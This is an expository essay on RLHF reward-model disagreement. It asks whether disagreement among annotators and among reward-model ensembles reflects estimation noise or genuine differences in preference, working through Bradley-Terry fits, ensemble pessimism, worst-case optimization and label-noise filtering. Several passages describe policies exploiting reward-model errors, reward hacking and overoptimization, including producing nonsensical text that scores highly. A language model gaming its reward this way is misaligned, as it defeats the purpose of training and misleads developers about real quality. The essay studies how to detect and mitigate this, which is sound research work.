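# Reward-model disagreement: estimation noise or real differences in preference

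## How disagreement arises among annotators and among reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' output. Annotators pick the response they prefer from each pair. A reward model learns from these choices to score any response, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. The method is appealing largely because comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one.

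Annotators often disagree. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites three studies from 2020 to 2022 in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Reward models also disagree, even when trained on identical data. One explanation is estimation noise, in which everyone values the same thing and the disagreement comes from errors in annotators' answers or in models fitted to limited data. The rival explanation is preference pluralism, in which people value different things and would disagree even if nobody made mistakes. Some answers may also express no stable preference, a possibility that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines by looking at how inconsistently each annotator answers.

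### From comparisons to a policy

Take a prompt $x$ and two responses, A and B. Nearly all reward modeling starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write as

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Because the formula depends only on the gap, adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

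The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). With $n$ comparisons, in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost, the fitted reward is

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

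Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 60 choose A. The likelihood is highest when $\sigma$ of the reward gap equals 0.6, which makes the gap $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If 99 had chosen A, the gap would be about 4.6. The annotators don't rate how much better A is, so the fit infers the strength of the preference from how often they disagree. The meaning of the 0.41 gap therefore depends on why the other 40 people chose B.

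Few real datasets contain 100 votes on a pair. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) notes that the major public preference datasets either have a single annotator per example or merge several answers into one label. The reward model then pools votes from different people across similar pairs. This has much the same effect as collecting many votes on one pair, except that we can't see how people split on any one pair.

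The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi$ over responses. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is typically the language model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$; it is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy moves towards responses that the reference model would rarely give. The penalty is there because reward models have flaws that a policy can exploit. Without it, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to produce nonsensical text that scores well.

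This problem has an exact solution, in which the policy reweights the reference model by the exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big).$$

If A and B are the only responses and the reference model gives them equally often, a reward gap of 0.41 gives the policy odds of $1.5^{1/\tau}$ for A over B. At $\tau = 1$ the policy answers A 60% of the time. With a lighter penalty of $\tau = 0.1$, it answers A 98% of the time, even though only a modest majority of the voters prefer A.

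### Two populations behind one split

Very different groups of people could cast votes that split 60–40 between A and B. In a uniform population, every person picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. In a divided population, 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, supply a framework that covers both. Each annotator $i$ has a personal utility $u_i$ for every response, and random noise perturbs it at the moment of choice, which gives that annotator a Bradley-Terry probability $P_i$ of preferring A. What the reward model fits is the average over the $n$ annotators:

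$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i(A \succ B \mid x).$$

The average $P_i$ is 0.6 in both populations. In the uniform population, every $P_i$ is 0.6. In the divided population, $P_i$ is 1 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, which is the limit where differences in utility are much larger than the noise.

The two populations share more than the same average. If 100 people are drawn at random from either large population and each is asked once, the number who choose A follows the same binomial distribution. Two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time in both ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), so a low agreement rate does not favor either explanation. Asking the same people a second time would distinguish the two, because nobody in the divided population ever changes their answer.

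Maximum likelihood gives a gap of 0.41 for both the uniform and the divided population, which leads to the same policy of answering A 98% of the time. The gap is a fair description of people in the uniform population, who each slightly prefer A but often choose B. It doesn't describe anyone in the divided population, where the policy gives two people in five the response they always reject. The standard Bradley-Terry fit cannot represent this difference because it assumes, as Liu and colleagues put it, that all annotators share one latent preference mechanism.

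### Three things called disagreement

So far the disagreement has been among annotators who split on one pair. It exists before anyone trains a model.

Reward models can also disagree after training on the same data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) independently trained an ensemble, or set, of ten copies of a small reward model with the same dataset and settings. The ten models gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer to the question of who created Superman.

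Some of that spread may be harmless. Training on comparisons doesn't fix a zero point for the scores, so two models can score the same response very differently and still rank every pair of responses alike. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, warns that raw scores are not comparable across models and converts them to ranks for comparisons between them. Accuracy is better evidence of disagreement than raw scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of cheaper ways to collect preference data, trained its reward model with five random seeds and tested each version on that benchmark. The overall score varied by only about 0.011, but the score in a category that depends on subtle differences between responses varied by 0.072. Retraining seems to change a model's judgments mainly when the responses are close.

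Reward models trained on different people's data may also disagree because those people have different preferences. *PAFO* (2026), a method for personalized reward models, starts from a model trained on everyone's data, which tends to learn the majority's preferences. It then continues training that model on a minority group's data to specialize it to that group. If the original and specialized models rank a pair differently, the majority and the minority may want different things.

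Annotators in the divided population split 60:40, but ten reward models trained on enough of their pooled votes will all settle near a reward gap of 0.41 in favor of A, so the ensemble will show almost no disagreement. If one model is trained on each camp separately, the gaps grow in opposite directions. Each camp votes unanimously, so a larger gap always raises the likelihood, and only regularization or stopping training early limits it. In the uniform population, models trained on any two groups of people would both settle near 0.41.

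Papers on reward uncertainty do not always separate estimation noise from real differences in preference. Banerjee and colleagues model an observed reward as the true reward plus Gaussian noise, and in one experiment they estimate that noise from their ensemble. In another, they ask language models to stand in for a diverse human population and give each text a range of scores, with a wider range where people would disagree strongly. They define the true reward as the midpoint of the range and treat its width as variance, which makes a simulated difference in preference mathematically identical to a fitting error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two separately, with one term for the spread among an ensemble's value estimates and another for the spread among human ratings, but it also treats the ratings as noisy samples of a single reward.

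### Where the disagreement comes from

The same person does not always give the same judgment twice. In a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge 75 pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a move to "about the same" counted as a change, so the changes were not necessarily all reversals. Still, the results are roughly in line with a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues, cited in Xu and Jurgens's survey of annotator disagreement, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference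 Data* (2026) adds that part of this variation may be systematic, because a rater's state changes as they work.

People also differ from one another, and not only in their values. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency, and of these only a difference in values amounts to preference pluralism. A common way to model the rest is to multiply the reward gap by a reliability parameter $\beta$ for each annotator, so that

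$$P(A \succ B \mid x, \beta) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]\big).$$

A careful annotator has a large $\beta$ and nearly always picks the response with the higher reward, while a careless one has a $\beta$ near zero and picks almost at random. As long as $\beta$ is positive, both pick the higher-reward response more than half the time. A standard reward model fitted to careless annotators would therefore assign rewards that are closer together than one fitted to careful annotators would, but with enough data it would rank the responses in the same order.

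Limited data and random seeds produce disagreement among reward models but not among annotators. Banerjee and colleagues observe that reward models typically learn from hundreds of thousands of comparisons, far less data than language models train on, and that the training procedure is itself random. When data are scarce, many reward functions fit about equally well, and the seed helps determine which one training finds. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating this kind of uncertainty, found that model size and initialization (the weights from which training starts) mattered most for performance. Models trained on the same dataset also share mistakes, so they can all be wrong even when they agree.

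Annotators may disagree because the task is poorly worded. When asked to pick "the better response," one may judge accuracy and another tone, and the two might agree if the instructions said which to judge. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites a finding by Dsouza and Kovatchev that the phrasing of the task and the choice of annotators shape disagreement in RLHF labels. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes among annotators' failure to follow instructions, items that lack the information needed to settle the answer, and questions that depend on personal values. It also reports that managers of annotation projects often treat every case of low agreement as error, although widespread low agreement more likely points to an ambiguous or impossible task. Retraining the annotators does not fix such a task. Bad wording also makes disagreement harder to explain, because it can produce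 stable, patterned differences between people who want the same thing.

| Source | Annotators split on one pair | Reward models differ after training on the same data | Reward models differ after training on different people's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's own inconsistency | Yes | Only indirectly: noisier labels leave more for the seed to decide | Yes, but it fades with more data if both groups err equally often |
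| Different values | Yes | Only indirectly, by making the pooled labels conflict | Yes, even with unlimited data |
| Limited data and random seeds | No | Yes | Yes |
| A badly worded task | Yes | Only indirectly: all the models learn from the same muddled answers | Yes, if the groups read the wording differently |

### One objective, two readings

The source of disagreement matters most when developers train a policy against several reward functions at once. Worst-case optimization chooses the policy by the lowest value that any reward function in a set assigns. *Projection Optimization* (2025), a paper on training for several objectives and groups, gives one version, here with $\tau$ again as the weight of the penalty:

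$$\max_\pi \Big[\min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r_k(x,y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

On the epistemic reading, the functions $r_k$ are competing estimates of one true reward, at most one of them is right, and taking the minimum guards against relying on a bad estimate. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) adopts this reading and derives the worst case over an ensemble as a limiting form of pessimism about an uncertain reward. On the distributive reading, the functions belong to different people or groups, all of them are right at once, and taking the minimum is a way of being fair to whoever fares worst. MaxMin-RLHF fits this reading. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) describe it in *SharedRep-RLHF* as learning a reward model for each group and optimizing for the group with the lowest reward.

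The formula doesn't depend on where its reward functions came from. If they are an ensemble trained on the pooled votes of the divided population, then with enough votes every function in the set will favor A. The minimum over them will also favor A, and no function in the set will reflect the preference of the 40% who always pick B.

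## The case for treating disagreement as error about one shared value

Reward models trained on the same labels with the same settings still score the same answer differently. This is the strongest case for estimation noise, because differences between the people who supplied the labels cannot explain why one model scores an answer high and another scores it low. At most, conflicting values make the labels noisier and the scores more dependent on chance. If developers wanted one reward function and training produced ten different ones, at least nine are wrong.

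A policy trained against a flawed reward model tends to exploit the flaws, so developers who treat disagreement as error have a reason to distrust any score on which their reward models disagree. Some researchers also treat disagreement among annotators as error and try to remove it from the training data.

### Ten models and one set of labels

Banerjee and colleagues trained their ten reward models on about 50,000 comparisons merged from public datasets. They started with Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model, and gave it a final layer that outputs a score. After partly training this model, they added nine more final layers, froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten layers. Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, a talk given while the project was under way, described ten models trained "completely independently." The ten in the later paper share everything except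 the final layer, so they are more alike than that description suggests.

The ten scores still differed a good deal. Banerjee and colleagues calculated their variance for each preferred response in four sets of test questions. The median variance was above 3 in every set, and some values reached about 14. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, and under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred.

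Banerjee and colleagues also looked at the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, which doesn't depend on a model's zero point. The gaps varied substantially across models too, so the models differ by more than a constant added to every score. They could still differ only in scale. If one model's gaps are all twice as large as another's, the two rank every pair the same way. The variance alone therefore doesn't show how often the ten models would prefer different responses.

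The design makes it unusually clear that the spread comes from how the layers were initialized and trained, which has nothing to do with what people want. All ten layers learned from the same labels, and they presumably saw the examples in the same order because one pass through the shared network feeds all of them. The main difference between them is therefore their starting weights. Some of the spread may also come from stopping early, since they trained for only half a pass through the data.

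In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a toy experiment with no disagreement between annotators. It had eight prompts and eight responses, with one correct response per prompt. For each prompt, a single perfect annotator compared the correct response with two wrong ones picked at random. The reward model trained on these labels was still wrong, and so was the policy trained on that reward model. Yan and colleagues attribute the errors to thin coverage and disturbances in training. At least five of the seven wrong responses to each prompt never appeared in a comparison, so no label for that prompt pushed their scores down.

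### Why a policy finds the errors

Training makes a policy more likely to come across a reward model's errors, because training favors high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. An error would do little harm if the policy came across it only by chance.

Suppose that every response to a prompt is equally good, and that the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 responses has an expected error of about 1.5, the highest of 100 about 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2, so choosing from more responses raises the expected score without improving the response.

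Training a policy with a KL penalty also selects for overestimated rewards. It reweights responses by $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $r$ is the estimated reward and $\tau$ is the penalty weight. If the errors in $r$ are normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the reweighting raises their average to $\sigma^2/\tau$. With $\sigma = 1$, cutting $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the average overestimate from 1 point to 10.

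Errors in reward scores do harm when the largest ones fall on bad responses. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, where the worst one also has the least certain score. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy scores and optimized a policy on each. The policy did worse than choosing among the three at random in 39% of cases, but in only 0.15% when the optimization took the variance of each score into account.

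They then tried the idea on GPT-2, a small, old language model. Their method increases the penalty for departing from the reference model on responses where the ten reward models disagree more. They trained 80 policies this way and 80 in the usual way, and used a larger reward model as the true reward. The average true reward was about the same (0.34 against 0.31, a difference within chance), but their method cut the share of policies that ended up worse than the reference model from 29% to 5%.

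### Three ways to combine an ensemble

A more common approach leaves the penalty alone and changes the score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a paper first released in 2023, compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ that an ensemble's members give a response:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\hat\sigma^2.$$

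Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the members' scores and $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response.

The mean cancels out some of the members' individual errors, but one bad member can still distort it. If four members score a poor response 0 and a fifth scores it 10, the mean is 2, which may be enough for the policy to favor that response. The minimum is 0. Using the minimum avoids overestimating a response as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate it, but one member's mistake can also give a good response a low score. The variance penalty lowers the score of any disputed response by an amount developers can adjust.

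The minimum in this list takes the lowest score for each response and then averages over responses, so the lowest score can come from different members for different responses. The worst-case formula in the previous section instead averages each reward function over the policy's responses and then takes the lowest average.

### One formula behind the rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three rules from a single idea. It replaces a response's score with a probability distribution $p$ over what the reward might be. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score a probability of $1/K$. An imaginary adversary may then swap $p$ for any other distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but has to pay for moving away from $p$:

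$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}.$$

The parameter $\beta$, unrelated to the annotator reliability $\beta$ of the previous section, sets the penalty for moving the adversary away from the ensemble's estimate. A high penalty keeps the adversary close to that estimate, while a low one lets it assume almost anything that some member predicts.

To solve the problem, let $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define a distribution $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Taking the logarithm of $Q/Q^*$ and averaging over $Q$ gives

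$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta \log Z.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the adversary's best choice is $Q^*$. What remains is the effective reward:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, $e^{-r/\beta}$ is close to $1 - r/\beta$, and the effective reward approaches the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the lowest score dominates the expectation because its exponential is the largest. For $K$ members, the effective reward lies between the minimum and the minimum plus $\beta \log K$, so it approaches the minimum as $\beta$ goes to zero. Keeping one more term of the expansion for large $\beta$ gives $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma^2$ is the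 variance. This is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, and it is exact when the distribution is normal.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean score is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. At $\beta = 1$ the expectation is $0.8e^{-2} + 0.2e^{2} \approx 1.586$, which makes the effective reward about −0.46.

| $\beta$ | Effective reward | Mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ |
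|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.20 (the mean) | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.60 |
| Near zero | −2 (the minimum) | Falls without limit |

At $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the weight on the two low scores from 20% to 93%, enough to make a response that most of the models score highly into one to avoid. The variance penalty approximates the exact formula well when $\beta$ is large, but below $\beta = 0.4$ it gives the response a lower score than any of the ten models does. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes this flaw but still recommends the variance penalty as the default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything more detailed. Even the variance estimate is imprecise, with a typical error of about 71% of its value in an ensemble of five.

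The derivation shows what each rule assumes, but it doesn't prove that pessimism is right. The same paper uses a Bayesian argument to derive an optimistic counterpart, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which would score the example at 1.78. If the ten scores were a correct probability distribution over the true reward, a developer who wanted the highest expected reward could use the mean. The case for pessimism depends on the ensemble being less reliable than that, particularly on the unusual responses that an optimized policy produces.

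### If the ten were people

Now suppose the ten scores come from ten people, each accurately reporting how much they value the response. The arithmetic is the same, but every figure means something different.

If 1.2 is the average of ten people's known preferences, it describes none of them, and it assumes that a point on one person's scale is worth as much as a point on another's. If the scores come from models trained to estimate the same reward, 1.2 is a best guess at one unknown quantity, and differences in scale are just another kind of error.

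The effective reward of −0.46 lowers the response's score in case the eight favorable models are wrong. If the scores instead represent ten people's preferences, that risk doesn't exist, because the eight who like the response aren't wrong about liking it. The formula then gives 93% of the weight to the other two people. Setting $\beta$ becomes a moral choice about how much priority to give those who like the response least, rather than a measure of distrust in the scores.

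Using the minimum score of −2 from a set of models guards against the possibility that the response is that bad. If the scores come from people, the response is actually worth −2 to two of them, and using the minimum lets those two overrule the other eight. That can be a deliberate choice, and MaxMin-RLHF similarly prioritizes the worst-off group. But it has to be justified on grounds of fairness, which the theory of ensembles doesn't address.

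Someone could also check the response and find that the eight models had overrated it, whereas no check could show that eight people's accurate reports were mistaken.

### Tests against a single gold standard

The experiments that made ensembles popular used a reward model in place of people. Coste and colleagues adopted a set-up from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which a large "gold" reward model serves as the true reward. The experimenters train smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimize a policy against the smaller models' scores and track its gold score. Typically the gold score rises for a while and then falls while the smaller models' scores keep rising, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

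The gold model in this case had 7 billion parameters and had itself been trained on human preferences. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated two responses to each of about 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one. To imitate disagreement among annotators, Coste and colleagues made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed. They usually trained five reward models on each version, varying only the random seed, and most of these models had 44 million parameters.

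They first tested best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, with $n$ up to 12,500. Compared with the average result from a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

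In reinforcement learning with PPO, the standard algorithm at the time, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, this took a weight of 0.2, which made the policy significantly worse. Disagreement within the ensemble also changed as the theory predicts. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy optimized the mean reward, but rose by only about 20% under the variance penalty. A policy that optimizes the mean seems to drift towards responses that some reward models overrate.

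These results support the epistemic reading, but the experiment assumed it by using one gold model to define what was good for everyone. Labels were reversed at random, so in every pair the response that the gold model scored higher still won 75% of the time. With enough data, a reward model would learn a gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, in that response's favor. Noise of this kind makes every preference look weaker without changing which response looks better.

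Real annotators who disagree 25% of the time may not be making errors about one shared value. A different experiment could have taken a quarter of the labels from a second gold model that encodes different preferences. The overall rate of disagreement might have been similar, but the experimenters would have had to decide which model's gold score to plot. Coste and colleagues show that ensembles help when there is one true reward, but their experiment cannot show that human disagreement consists of errors about such a reward.

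### Errors that all members share

Even on the epistemic reading, an ensemble catches only some errors. Write member $k$'s score as

$$r_k = r^* + b + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that all members share and $\varepsilon_k$ is an error peculiar to one of them. If the individual errors are independent, averaging $K$ members divides their variance by $K$. It leaves $b$ untouched, and so does the variance penalty, because a shared error creates no disagreement to penalize. If all ten models in the example had wrongly scored the response 2, then the mean, the minimum and the effective reward at any $\beta$ would all be 2.

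*Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, concludes in its subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking." *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* reports that Eisenstein and colleagues, like Coste and colleagues, found that ensembles help in both best-of-n sampling and PPO, but also that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same way. Taking the minimum score could even do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was too small or its members too similar. Then, taking the minimum loses the benefits of averaging and adds little protection.

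The members are likely to share errors because they have so much in common. The five models in the experiment by Coste and colleagues shared training data and a pretrained starting point, and the ten by Banerjee and colleagues shared a frozen network. If annotators tend to reward long answers, for instance, every member will learn to reward them too.

Later work has mostly tried to moderate this pessimism. Yan and colleagues argue that optimizing only the worst-case score makes a policy mediocre everywhere, so they combine that score with the one from a main reward model. In their toy problem, adding three reward models with different seeds and giving the worst case 60% of the weight was enough to recover the correct policy. In full-scale tests on 16 benchmarks, their method beat standard RLHF by about 4% in average accuracy over long training runs. That version also changed how the reward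 models represent uncertainty, so the gain doesn't come from the worst-case term alone.

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, do without an ensemble. They start from direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and put an interval around the reward that the data imply for each response. The worst case is then the bottom of every interval:

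$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y) - \kappa(x,y)}{\tau}\right).$$

The penalty $\kappa$ is half the width of the interval. It is large for responses that appear in few comparisons or connect only loosely to the rest of the data. This addresses a weakness of ensembles, whose members can all give similar scores by chance to a response that the data barely cover. In a small simulated world with safe and risky actions, the method earned a return of 0.609 against 0.570 for the ordinary version and broke 73% fewer constraints. The evidence from language models is much more limited. On a model with half a billion parameters, a simplified version left accuracy at 58%.

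Ahmed and colleagues also prove that their intervals contain the true reward with high probability. The proof assumes that a single true reward generated all the comparisons. In the divided population, the interval would keep narrowing around a gap of 0.41, which doesn't match anyone's preference.

### Treating annotators' disagreement as label noise

The errors discussed so far are in the reward models. Extending this view to the labels is more contentious, because one person's answer then counts as a mistake based on how other people answered.

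Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated what share of each of five public datasets is mislabeled. The estimates were 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer and 6.09% for UltraFeedback, but 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP. In HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, 125,334 of the 321,600 samples looked suspicious.

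These figures come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool, not from the training method that the paper proposes. Cleanlab implements confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. In outline, it trains a classifier on part of the data and has it predict the labels of the rest, so that no example's own label affects its prediction. For each label, it then averages the probability that the classifier gave that label across the examples that carry it, and uses this average as a threshold. The tool flags an example as probably mislabeled if the classifier's probability for a different label exceeds that label's threshold.

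A flag therefore means that a label differs from what one would expect given the other labels. Suppose the votes split 60–40 on a large set of pairs, and a classifier has correctly learned to give A a probability of 0.6. The thresholds are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Both labels meet their thresholds on every pair, so the method chooses A, the more probable label, and flags every vote for B. This is 40% of the votes whether the population is uniform or divided, but in the uniform population the flagged votes are choices that everyone makes some of the time, while in the divided population they are all the votes of one camp.

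The rate for HH-RLHF may also reflect how its responses were labeled. Pan and colleagues train on single responses with a score each, not on comparisons, so the 321,600 samples are probably individual responses that took their labels from the comparisons they appeared in. A bad response can win a comparison because the alternative was even worse, and its "preferred" label then looks like an error when the response is judged alone, although the annotator made none. This would fit the estimated rates, which are 39% and 48% for the two datasets built from comparisons and between 1% and 6% for the three that offer ratings of single responses. The HH-RLHF rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many of its comparisons are wrong.

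The paper's own method uses the estimated noise rate to decide how much data to ignore. It matches each labeled response with the reward model's predictions for similar responses and scores the mismatch, which is high when the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the prediction. It then leaves the data with the highest scores unmatched, so those labels don't affect training. If Cleanlab estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong, the method keeps 80% of the data.

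To test it, Pan and colleagues took the three datasets with low estimated noise, treated their labels as correct and reversed some of them at random. With 20% of labels reversed, the method's mean squared error on untouched test labels was 0.063 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training, and 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.089. A policy trained with the resulting reward model also refused harmful requests slightly more often, with a safety score of 0.745 instead of 0.727 on one benchmark. As in the ensemble experiments, the correct answer was fixed in advance and the noise was random, so the test included no real differences in preference that the method could discard.

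One objection is that some flagged labels in real data are a minority's sincere preferences. Pan and colleagues list "subjective interpretation standards" alongside fatigue as a cause of noise, which suggests that their definition of noise covers at least some of these preferences. They also acknowledge that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent with similar examples than incorrect ones. A minority's labels don't meet this condition whenever the majority has labeled most of the similar examples.

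People tend to reverse their own judgments within days, which shows that many labels are mistakes. Leaving these mistakes in makes the reward model worse for everyone, which is a good reason to filter them out. Pooling the votes also removes most of a minority's influence before any filtering takes place. In the divided population, a policy with a light KL penalty ($\tau = 0.1$) already answers A 98% of the time, so a defender of filtering can argue that filtering takes away little more.

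The reply is weaker when the penalty is heavier. At $\tau = 1$, the policy trained on all the votes still answers B 40% of the time. Once the filter has removed the votes for B, the remaining votes are unanimous, and a policy trained on them almost never answers B. Filtering would therefore greatly harm the minority, if the flagged votes do come from a minority. Cleanlab's calculation can't show whether they do, because it doesn't use any information about who cast them.

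## The case for treating disagreement as real difference between people

Removing minority votes from the training data does no harm if those votes are mistakes, but for many pairs of responses it is hard to say what the mistake would be. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response goes through the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. An annotator who prefers the short answer hasn't misread anything, and neither more data nor a larger reward model would show that they are wrong.

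If most disagreement is like this, pooling the votes merges people who want different things into one imaginary annotator, as in the divided population, rather than cancelling out errors.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two datasets for which they could obtain each annotator's answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it drew on 227 annotators, and each pair has four annotations, two from crowdworkers and two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Its original release gave only average scores and left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

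In 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. These rates alone don't show that people want different things, because four annotators who each picked the better response 88% of the time, with independent errors, would also split on about 40% of pairs.

The argument therefore depends on why the annotators disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of reasons. Three of them then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories the same way, and their agreement was moderate. A pair can fall into several categories, so the shares add up to about 160%. The last column of the table is an interpretation, not a finding of the paper.

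| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% | Taste |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Taste, or different guesses about the reader |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Values |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Values |
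| One way of refusing or another | 20% | 0% | Values or taste |
| Refusals over what the model can do | 4% | 4% | Mostly judgments of fact |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Unclear task |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% | Missed mistakes, or different views of how much they matter |

Style accounts for much of the disagreement, and errors account for at most a quarter of the pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" and that annotators' mistakes explain far fewer. Conflicts over values, such as whether to help with a potentially harmful request, are common only in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from a harmlessness dataset. The share of value conflicts seems to depend heavily on what users ask.

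Disagreement over underspecified prompts doesn't fit either explanation well. When one user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. Two annotators with identical tastes could disagree because they guessed differently at what the user meant, and a clearer request would remove the disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement from unclear guidelines as noise and reserves the word "signal" for tasks that require annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

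The taxonomy's main weakness is that the researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement by reading the responses, without asking the annotators or having them judge the pairs again. Someone who prefers the short answer today might not prefer it next week, as the repeat judgments described earlier suggest. Xu and colleagues hold that differences in preference labels express diverse human values, not annotation errors, but they concede that the two are hard to separate in practice.

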